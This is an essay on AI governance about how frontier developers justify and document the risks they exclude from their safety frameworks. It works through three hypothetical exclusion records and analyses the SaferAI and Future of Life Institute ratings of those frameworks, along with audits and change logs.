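The three records below come from the developer of the same hypothetical text-only model. The first is short because the reason for the exclusion is a fact about the model's design.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk and source | People use the model to generate forged video of real people. AI Risk Repository, version 4, "Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation" |
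| Scope | Model 1, in the company's app and programming interface, from 1 December 2026 |
| Type of reason | Cannot apply to this model |
| Evidence | The public specification lists text as the only output. No company product connects the model to a video generator |
| Contrary evidence and dissent | The model can write scripts and instructions for other companies' video generators, and customers can connect it to one. No reviewer dissented |
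| Confidence | High |
| Decision and review | The head of safety decided. An engineer from outside the model team checked the specification and the product list |
| Handled elsewhere | The fraud assessment covers scripts and instructions for forged video |
| Reopening condition and review date | The company offers video output, or connects the model to a video generator, in any product. The exclusion lapses on that day. Review by 1 June 2027 |
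| Changes | First version |

Anyone who reads the company's product announcements can tell whether the condition has been met. The entry on contrary evidence is the most useful part of the record. Without it, the developer might have assumed that because it had good reason to exclude the risk of the model making forged videos, it could also exclude the risk of the model helping people make them.

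### A harder exclusion: nuclear weapons

Here the developer argues that a would-be bomb-maker faces barriers that a language model cannot remove. The test scores are invented, and a real record would cite a source for each factual claim.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk and source | The model helps a non-state group to build a nuclear explosive. AI Risk Repository, version 4, "Cyberattacks and weapons" |
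| Scope | Model 1, all forms of access, 1 December 2026 to 30 November 2027. The company still assesses help to states and radiological devices |
| Type of reason | Negligible |
| Evidence | Material: the group would need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large industrial facilities to make and which states guard. Engineering: it would then have to process the material and build a working device. The model scores 35% on a public engineering test on which specialists score 80% |
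| Contrary evidence and dissent | A group that stole the material would already have overcome the main barrier. One of four reviewers believes that the engineering test underestimates the model |
| Confidence | High for the material barrier, moderate for the engineering barrier |
| Decision and review | The chief executive decided. Four nuclear specialists, whom a government laboratory chose, reviewed the evidence |
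| Handled elsewhere | The usage-policy team blocks requests for weapon designs and publishes the number twice a year |
| Reopening condition and review date | Either the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) or a government confirms the loss of weapon-usable material in an amount the agency classes as significant, or a system card reports that one of the company's models has scored above 60% on the engineering test. The company must publish a new decision within 30 days. Review by 30 November 2027 |
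| Changes | The previous version also excluded help to states. The company restored that risk after the review |

The two barriers need separate conditions. The material barrier depends on guards and inspectors and could fail without any change in AI, whereas the engineering barrier weakens as models improve. Outsiders can track the material barrier through public statements and the engineering barrier through system cards. But governments may keep a theft secret, so the annual review should include people with access to classified information.

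The material argument is much weaker for states, because a state may already have uranium or the means to enrich it, and expert engineering help could then save it time. The developer therefore narrowed the exclusion. Splitting a hazard can be a way to exclude all of it piece by piece, as the regulators of Yucca Mountain feared, but here the other pieces stay on the list.

All four reviewers accept the material barrier, but one disputes the engineering barrier. Whether the record meets the standard of scientific agreement therefore depends on whether the exclusion needs both. If the material barrier is enough by itself, the exclusion is sound until somebody loses a significant amount of material. If it isn't, the record falls short of the standard, because only three of the four reviewers accept the engineering barrier.

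The developer should also acknowledge that excluding nuclear weapons departs from common practice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most safety frameworks focus on CBRN threats, among others. This is only weak evidence against the exclusion, because many companies treat CBRN as a single domain and may never have assessed nuclear weapons separately.

### A failed exclusion: harmful manipulation

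In the third record, the developer excludes manipulation because it is hard to measure.

| Field | What the developer wrote | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Risk and source | Harmful manipulation | With no published entry, this could mean election campaigns, scams or dependent users |
| Scope | All current and future models | Nobody has examined the future models |
| Type of reason | No reliable measurement exists | This does not show that the risk is negligible or cannot apply |
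| Evidence | Three papers on the weaknesses of persuasion experiments | They show that the tests are poor, not that harm is unlikely |
| Contrary evidence and dissent | None | Several developers added manipulation to their frameworks in 2025 |
| Confidence | High | The developer is confident about the tests and gives no view on the risk |
| Decision and review | The head of evaluations decided, with no reviewer | That person's team would have had to build the tests |
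| Handled elsewhere | Usage policy | The entry names no team and no work |
| Reopening condition and review date | When the science matures | Nobody could show that this had happened |
| Changes | None | No problem, if true |

The developer could quickly correct most of these entries, but the exclusion would still fail because being hard to assess is the wrong type of reason for excluding a risk. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) instead recommends that organisations consider ways of tracking risks that they cannot easily assess with existing techniques.

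The developer should therefore mark manipulation as assessed, use the imperfect methods it has, such as experiments and investigations of suspicious accounts, and record that it has postponed setting a threshold. The record also needs to state what would end the postponement. For example, the developer could promise a provisional threshold within 90 days if a government AI institute or a peer-reviewed journal reports an experiment in which a publicly available model moved people's opinions at least five percentage points further than human-written messages did, and the difference was still there a month later. It would publish a threshold by 1 December 2027 in any case.

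Five points is arbitrary, and another developer might defend three or eight. But once the figure is written down, anyone can compare a new experiment with it. Before adopting the condition, the developer would have to check that no published experiment already meets it.

### Secrecy, lawsuits and cost

Some evidence is too dangerous to publish. In the nuclear record, the reviewers' detailed arguments might show which step a bomb-maker finds hardest. The developer can keep a public version of the record and a restricted one. The public version would contain the risk, the scope, the type of reason, the level of confidence, whether anyone dissented, the condition for reopening the exclusion, and the dates. The restricted version would add test questions, results for individual steps and the reviewers' reasoning. The developer should explain its redactions, as SB 53 requires for frameworks, and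 say which outsiders have read the removed material.

California already has a confidential channel of this kind for reports of critical safety incidents under SB 53, which are exempt from the state's public records law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). A regulator could accept restricted exclusion records on similar terms.

The law firm ZwillGen warns companies that excessive redaction may make their disclosures less effective. One way to check for this is to ask whether a reader of the public version can still tell if the condition for reopening the exclusion has been met. If publishing that condition would be hazardous, the developer can refer to the restricted test by number and publish only whether the model passed it. The drawback is that outsiders then have to trust the reviewers.

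Attackers might also use a public list of exclusions to learn where nobody is testing. They can already learn much of this from the tests listed in a system card. For the few exclusions where publication would add to the danger, the developer could show the record to a regulator first and publish it later.

The legal objection is harder to answer. A written exclusion proves that the company knew about the risk, and a plaintiff could use it as TEPCO's critics used its tsunami calculation. SB 53's penalties for false statements add to the legal risk. Non-disclosure agreements are another problem. According to the legal writer Andrea Martinez, they usually allow disclosures that the law compels, but probably not discretionary ones. No law clearly requires a public record of exclusions, so a developer that quoted a contractor's confidential test results could breach its agreement. It should get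 the contractor's consent or rely on evidence that it is free to publish.

An accurate record that admits doubt is harder to call misleading than a flat assurance of safety, but it still carries some legal risk for the company. Company lawyers may well advise writing less. Legislators could change that advice by requiring the record or by protecting records written in good faith.

Small developers might reasonably fear the workload. SB 53 exempts companies with lower revenue from some of its duties (Mayer Brown, 2025), but revenue is a poor guide for exclusions because a small company can also release a dangerous model. It is better to match the effort to the severity of the risk and the amount of doubt. Suppose a coverage table has 300 rows that take five minutes each, 20 simple exclusions take half an hour each, and four disputed ones take a week each. The table and the simple exclusions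 need about 35 hours, so four of the roughly five weeks of work go to the disputed cases, where the effort is most useful.

Companies that build on another developer's model could save more time by reusing that developer's records, but at present they rarely can. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) found that customers would benefit from safety cases for the underlying models, but that frontier developers do not make these safety cases available.

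### When paperwork replaces thought

A company could fill in all ten fields without anyone thinking about the risk. Safety cases in the British armed forces had this problem. Charles Haddon-Cave, a judge, led the Nimrod Review, an inquiry into the 2006 loss of a military aircraft. In *Zen and Safety Cases* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), he recalls that the aircraft's safety case missed obvious risks and that the system produced "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. The faults included excessive length, obscure language, routine outsourcing and a prior assumption that the aircraft was safe. He wanted safety cases to be succinct, proportionate and "home-grown", and proposed calling them "risk cases".

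This suggests that the record of an exclusion should be public, a page or two long, and written by people who know the model. Language models make the problem worse because they can produce a fluent justification for any exclusion in seconds. Barrett and colleagues warn that documents may now look coherent without anyone understanding them. To find arguments that are too tidy, they suggest asking, for example, whether the writers have removed dissenting views, or whether the case holds together only because they narrowed the system's boundary. A reviewer could ask both questions about the nuclear record, which narrows its scope and has a dissenter.

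They also want decision-makers to list what they do not understand and to say whether the decision depends on it. The chief executive in the nuclear example does not need to know how the engineering test works if somebody trustworthy does, but does need to understand why stolen plutonium would reopen the question. Other proposed checks include defending the case without AI help and finding the flaw in a plausible AI-written argument.

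The evidence for these checks is limited. Barrett and colleagues tried their method on two scenarios and designed tests of understanding, but had no one take the tests. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. A reviewer can still easily question the person who signed the record. If that person cannot explain what would change the decision, the reviewer should send the record back.

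## What can outside assessors do with documented reasons?

Outside assessors can test a written reason by looking up the evidence, as NRC staff did for Yucca Mountain. They can also compare how different developers justify leaving out the same risk.

Outside assessors can also notice when a list changes. On 15 April 2025, OpenAI published its revised *Preparedness Framework*, with its reasons for removing persuasion. A day later, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company would stop assessing models for that risk before release. By contrast, when Anthropic removed nuclear weapons from its policy without giving a reason, GovAI could only guess why.

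Finally, outsiders can check whether a developer does what it said it would. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. If a developer publishes a condition for reconsidering a risk it excluded, outsiders can also check whether it acts once that condition is met.

### How SaferAI scored twelve frameworks

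SaferAI has scored companies on how well they justify their exclusions. For that study, Stelling and colleagues applied 65 criteria to the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published them under the Seoul commitments, using the versions available in October 2025. Campos, whose risk management scheme the criteria follow, co-wrote the study.

The scale has seven levels: 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100%. A company gets 0% if its framework does not mention the matter, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, and 50% if it gives adequate information but leaves important gaps. The levels are closer together near the ends because the team wanted to distinguish a complete absence from a minimal effort.

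One researcher scored all the criteria on risk identification, analysis and treatment, and another scored governance. Two more reviewed the scores for consistency, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. Every score for exclusions therefore began as one person's judgement, and the final figures do not show how much independent raters would have disagreed.

The team counted only what companies wrote in their frameworks. SaferAI's first ratings had also included model cards and research papers, which could favour large companies because they publish more. The narrower rule makes the comparison fairer, but it gives companies no credit for reasons they publish elsewhere, such as the criteria Anthropic later published in its risk report.

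Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

### The criteria for coverage and exclusions

Two of the 65 criteria concern known risks. Under criterion 1.1.1, assessors check whether a framework covers the main risks in the literature. For chatbots, Stelling and colleagues list cybersecurity, CBRN, manipulation, automated AI research and loss of control. A company earns more credit if it divides loss of control into parts, such as deception and autonomous replication, or cites the taxonomies it used.

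Under criterion 1.1.2, assessors check whether the company has clearly justified and documented any exclusion from that list. The justification must be strong and rest on scientific literature or consensus, openly explained threat modelling, or named outside experts. The company earns further credit for naming risks it might add later and stating exactly what would lead it to add them.

This standard is easier to meet than Campos and colleagues' rule, which requires scientific agreement. A company could satisfy the criterion with its own analysis, even if many scientists disagreed, as long as it published enough for them to see its reasons.

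Each criterion can also make up for the other. A company that covers all five risks and divides loss of control into parts has excluded nothing on the list, so it can earn full marks for exclusions without justifying any. A company that leaves out some of the five can still do well on coverage if it scores above 50% on exclusions. For example, a company that omits manipulation but publishes a careful threat model and the signed opinions of independent experts might score 75% on exclusions, in which case the omission need not lower its coverage score.

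No company has managed this. OpenAI has the highest score for exclusions, and its 50% falls just short of the requirement.

| Company | Coverage of known risks (1.1.1) | Justified exclusions (1.1.2) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 75% | 50% | 63% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 10% | 43% |
| Anthropic | 50% | 25% | 38% |
| G42 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| xAI | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| Magic | 50% | 0% | 25% |
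| Meta | 25% | 10% | 18% |
| NVIDIA | 25% | 10% | 18% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 0% | 13% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 13% |
| Naver | 25% | 0% | 13% |
| Cohere | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The two criteria have equal weight, so the combined score is their average. OpenAI scored 75% and 50%, which gives 62.5%, rounded to 63% in the study.

OpenAI probably leads because of its five tests and its Research Categories. Stelling and colleagues praise it for having clearer criteria than its rivals for deciding whether to track a risk, and for dividing loss of control into several research categories. Both features fit the rating criteria. But the raters may not have accepted OpenAI's case for dropping persuasion, since it could have scored 50% even with a weak argument about one risk.

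Anthropic gave a reason for leaving out persuasion, but the team found its explanation of why it prioritised some risks over others particularly weak, citing cyber operations as an example. G42 named outside collaborators who helped refine its list of domains, which may account for its score of 25%. Amazon scored zero because it did not explain why it left out persuasion and loss of control.

Google DeepMind's 10% is harder to understand, because its framework covers all five risks on the list and so might seem to have little to justify. The framework treats misalignment mainly as instrumental reasoning, a model's ability to work out the steps towards a goal of its own, and sets two levels of that ability. The raters may have judged this too narrow to count as dividing up loss of control, though another rater could reasonably have given a higher score.

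Exclusions also have little effect on a company's total score. They account for 5% of it, because they make up half of the classification of known risks, which is 40% of risk identification, which is a quarter of the total. If xAI went from no justification to a perfect one, its total would rise from 16% to 21%. The separate score for exclusions is therefore more useful to anyone interested in them.

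### Did the frameworks improve, or did the scoring change?

SaferAI's scores had already appeared in July 2025, in the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). The index grades leading companies on six areas of safety and used SaferAI's assessment of their frameworks. Five companies appear in both sets of scores.

| Company | Coverage, July → October 2025 | Exclusions, July → October 2025 | Framework |
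|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% → 50% | 10% → 25% | Version 2.2, from May 2025 |
| OpenAI | 50% → 75% | 10% → 50% | Version 2, from April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 25% → 75% | 10% → 10% | Version 2.0 replaced by 3.0 in September |
| Meta | 25% → 25% | 0% → 10% | Version 1.1 |
| xAI | 25% → 50% | 0% → 0% | February draft replaced in August |

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework added harmful manipulation, and this change probably explains much of the company's rise in coverage. xAI had also rewritten its framework. But Stelling and colleagues say that only these two companies updated their frameworks during their analysis. OpenAI's version 2 and Anthropic's version 2.2 were already public during the Future of Life Institute's evidence-gathering period, from 24 March to 24 June 2025.

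The scoring is therefore the most likely cause of OpenAI's jump from 10% to 50% on exclusions. SaferAI had reorganised its criteria in the meantime. The criterion in the Future of Life Institute's July score sheet was whether exclusions "are justified and documented", and in the later study it was whether they "are clearly justified and documented". The new wording sounds stricter, but three of the five scores rose and none fell. The added credit for naming risks that might later be included in the list would have helped OpenAI in particular.

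A 40-point change for what appears to be the same text is larger than the 25-point gap between OpenAI and Anthropic in October. So the scores are better for telling whether a company offers any justification than for ranking companies that each offer a little. Assessors who want to measure progress should rescore old frameworks whenever they revise their criteria.

### What a change log adds

Rescoring is only possible if outsiders can tell what changed. METR lists plans for periodic updates among the common elements of frontier safety policies, but planning to update a policy does not commit a developer to explaining each change.

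Stelling and colleagues compared old and new texts and found several commitments that had become weaker or vaguer. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside teams test its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may" give such teams unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind's version 2.0 gave a doubling of the pace of progress between 2020 and 2024 as an example of substantial acceleration in AI research. Version 3.0 refers to "historical rates" and gives no number. The company also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function".

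Such a change may be an honest correction. If Google DeepMind found that nobody could measure a doubling reliably, removing the figure would be sensible, and the company could explain the reason in one line of a change log.

OpenAI's changes relate more directly to exclusions. In its December 2023 framework, the company called its tracked categories "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised a dedicated workstream to identify new ones. Stelling and colleagues record that OpenAI dropped this emphasis in version 2. Someone who reads only the current text would see a method for choosing risks but not know that the company had once promised to keep looking for omissions.

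Assessors can also compare the date of a change with other events. Anthropic amended its security standard on malicious insiders in May 2025, a week before it released Claude Opus 4, which had to meet the amended standard. Because the company logged the change, outsiders could ask whether the upcoming release had influenced it.

Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining at length why version 3 of its policy removed its commitment to pause development unilaterally. They treat this as evidence that companies can be open about such changes. But a general account can leave individual exclusions unexplained, as happened with the exclusion of nuclear weapons. A useful log therefore needs an entry for each risk the company adds, removes or redefines.

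### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts for letter grades. In the July 2025 edition of its index, an A meant that a safety framework "virtually guarantees prevention of catastrophic risks", and a C meant that it would prevent them with moderate confidence. SaferAI instead gives percentages, which measure how fully a company's framework describes particular practices.

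The Future of Life Institute has since published two more editions. The *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, graded eight companies. Its evidence on frameworks consisted of written descriptions presented alongside the EU's Code of Practice, and these descriptions included Anthropic's reason for leaving out persuasion. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covered nine companies and 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. It used SaferAI's indicators and some of SaferAI's evidence, but seven outside reviewers did all the grading.

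| Company | Framework grade, July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D+ | D+ | D |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F |

The Future of Life Institute raised Anthropic's grade from C+ to B- over the period in which Anthropic dropped three risks from its policy without explanation. The reviewers noticed the new policy, and the institute urges Anthropic to reverse its retreat from pausing development, set quantitative thresholds, give prevention as much attention as detection, and strengthen safeguards for military use. None of these recommendations concerns the three dropped risks.

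A domain grade is too broad to track exclusions. Risk identification is one of four indicators behind it, and each reviewer decides how to weight them. The institute averages the reviewers' grades and keeps the individual ones confidential. A reviewer who was unhappy with Anthropic's treatment of nuclear weapons risk might still have given the company a good grade for its risk reports and audit plans.

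The reviewers can still identify particular gaps. In the 2026 edition, they criticised xAI's evaluations for "gaping holes", such as the absence of data on automated AI research. That comment is more useful to xAI than its D grade because it shows the company what to examine.

SaferAI also updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Its October 2025 scores are therefore a record of that time. Anthropic's 25% on exclusions, for example, was for a policy that the company has since replaced.

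### What a score can miss

Public raters mostly judge what companies say they will do, so they can overrate a company that doesn't follow through. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) found that implementation of safety frameworks can be mixed, and xAI's missing model card is one example. Raters can also underrate a company that examined a risk thoroughly but never published its reasoning. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and must assume their official reports are truthful. It sends companies a survey to fill some of the gaps, but four of the nine did not answer in 2026.

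Stelling and colleagues defend judging the published text because a framework is a continuing commitment, whereas a model card describes one occasion, and because companies have little reason to keep harmless parts of their plans private. They also suggest that a safety team too weak to influence the company's public promises may be too weak to influence its decisions. This is plausible, but a low score still does not prove that nobody inside the company considered a risk.

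Smaller companies may also find it easier to promise a lot. Companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta had the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria. The study suggests that the leading developers might learn from them, but the smaller companies may just face less pressure to carry out what they write.

The choice of reference list matters even more for exclusions. Stelling and colleagues cite the 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues and the AI Risk Repository as examples of the literature a framework should cover. Both include discrimination, privacy and misinformation, but none of the three is among the five risks the raters look for in a chatbot developer's framework. A company could ignore them and still earn full marks for coverage and exclusions. Cohere and NVIDIA, whose frameworks include discrimination, scored only 10% and 25% for coverage.

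A short list is defensible for a study of catastrophic risk. But the raters have also excluded risks by using one, and they should justify this as they ask companies to do. They could publish a second score based on a broader taxonomy, so that readers can see how much a company's position depends on the list.

SaferAI discloses that it helped to write G42's framework, which is a more direct conflict of interest. G42 came third overall, with 24%, and tied with Anthropic for second place on exclusions. SaferAI's advice may simply have made the framework better, but raters tend to recognise and approve of practices they recommended themselves, so someone without a connection to SaferAI should have scored G42.

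Raters may also reward disclosure more than sound decisions. Cohere explicitly excludes CBRN and automated AI research as too speculative, but does not explain how it reached that view or what would change it. Microsoft includes both but gives no reason for the risks it omits. On exclusions alone, Cohere scores 10% and Microsoft 0%, although Microsoft examines more of the severe risks. Averaging the exclusions score with the coverage score corrects for this and puts Microsoft slightly ahead.

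The correction would be weaker if Cohere wrote a longer and more polished defence. Raters would then have to judge whether its argument was true, which requires specialists in biology and weapons as well as risk management. The SaferAI team had to give 780 scores, on 65 criteria for each of twelve companies, and nobody can investigate that many claims as closely as NRC staff investigated DOE's account of groundwater.

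### Reviewers with inside access

Some of these problems require reviewers who can see unpublished test results, read internal discussions and question staff. Whether these reviewers catch a bad exclusion depends heavily on what the company asks them to check. Stelling and colleagues distinguish between audits of whether a company followed its procedures, whether its safeguards work, and whether it identified and evaluated its risks correctly. Only an audit of risk identification is designed to find a bad exclusion. A company that never listed manipulation as a risk could still pass a procedural audit by following its framework.

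Most of the audits that companies promised by October 2025 would not examine exclusions. G42 promised annual external audits of its compliance with its framework. Anthropic promised a review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". OpenAI promised outside checks of its security controls and safeguards, but not of its risk assessments. Illinois's compulsory audits will be limited in much the same way.

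Some companies had promised outsiders a role in threat modelling. Anthropic, G42 and xAI each scored 50% for having outsiders validate their risk models, the highest score of any company. Six of the other nine scored 10% or less. Outside experts can do little about exclusions if they see only the scenarios the company chose to keep. SaferAI therefore asks companies, in its criteria, to publish the wider set of risk models they considered before choosing priorities, with dangerous details removed.

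Version 3 of Anthropic's policy provides for external review of its risk reports, and that review could go further than a procedural check. A reviewer with access to the underlying work could ask how the company applied its risk-selection criteria to nuclear weapons, who disagreed, and whether anyone considered the evidence from Mythos Preview before leaving out cyberattacks. An outsider who reads only the published report may notice a gap but cannot find out how the company made the decision.

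Such a review needs a broad enough remit. If the company asks only whether its conclusions about sabotage are sound, the reviewer may answer that question well and never mention cyberattacks. The company should ask which serious risks are missing and allow the reviewer to publish the answer. None of the twelve companies had promised in its framework to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression, and all twelve scored 0% on that criterion.

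Reviewers also need to be independent of the company. In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies about each evaluator's financial and governance ties to the company, and its commercial dependence on it. An auditor that earns half its income from one developer has a reason to accept a poorly justified exclusion, however much access it has. Companies could reduce the problem by publishing these ties, or a regulator could choose the auditor.

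The Future of Life Institute has recently advised Google DeepMind to establish an independent audit and Meta to create auditing mechanisms for its framework, but these recommendations do not settle how auditors should treat exclusions. An audit that covered exclusions could start from the developer's coverage table. The auditor would check that no entry was missing, then examine the records behind the entries marked "excluded".

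Auditors would probably not have time to read every record, and a random sample might miss an important one. Suppose a developer has documented 100 exclusions, ten of which are unsound. An auditor who reads ten at random has about a 67% chance of finding at least one of the unsound ones. If only one is unsound, the chance falls to 10%. Auditors would do better to read every exclusion that concerns a potentially catastrophic risk and sample the rest.

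### Does assessment change what companies do?

Stelling and colleagues give several reasons to expect public scores to influence companies. Firms care about their reputations with regulators and potential employees, and a rival's better practice shows what is feasible. Investors and customers may also use the results. For example, *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), in the trade publication eWeek, recommends the index more as a guide to how suppliers govern themselves than as a ranking of products. These expectations are reasonable, but there is little evidence that assessment has changed AI companies' behaviour.

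Companies pay attention to the index. In July 2025, only three of seven companies, OpenAI, Zhipu AI and xAI, answered the Future of Life Institute's survey. Fortune (2025) reported that five of eight answered for the December edition. By 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had all answered, though xAI had stopped. Answering a survey is a small step, but it gives assessors information that companies had not published.

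Meta's framework changed in ways that critics had asked for. Stelling and colleagues had noted that it did not mention loss of control. The 2026 index credits Meta with provisions on loss of control and a more detailed account of how it identifies risks. Meta's framework grade rose from D+ to C-. Google DeepMind added manipulation two months after the July 2025 index gave it 25% for coverage.

The law explains both changes at least as well, since the EU's Code of Practice, which makes covering both risks compulsory, also appeared in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute itself connects the fuller frameworks of 2026 with approaching deadlines in the United States and the EU. Where companies had less legal or commercial reason to act, its advice often had no visible effect. It urged Zhipu AI and DeepSeek to publish safety frameworks in July 2025, and a year later neither had done so. Over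 the same period, it found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development unilaterally.

Exclusions are a better test of the raters' influence because SaferAI asks companies to justify them and no law clearly does. If companies started explaining their exclusions, legal deadlines would therefore be a less likely cause. So far, the results are discouraging. xAI and Google DeepMind both issued new frameworks within about two months of the July 2025 scores, but xAI's score for exclusions stayed at 0% and Google DeepMind's at 10%.

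Two months may have been too short for either company to respond, particularly if its new text was nearly finished. Anthropic had longer, and its February 2026 risk report included its criteria for choosing threat models, but not how it applied them to the risks it dropped. This partly meets SaferAI's request, though nothing in the public record shows that the scores prompted it.
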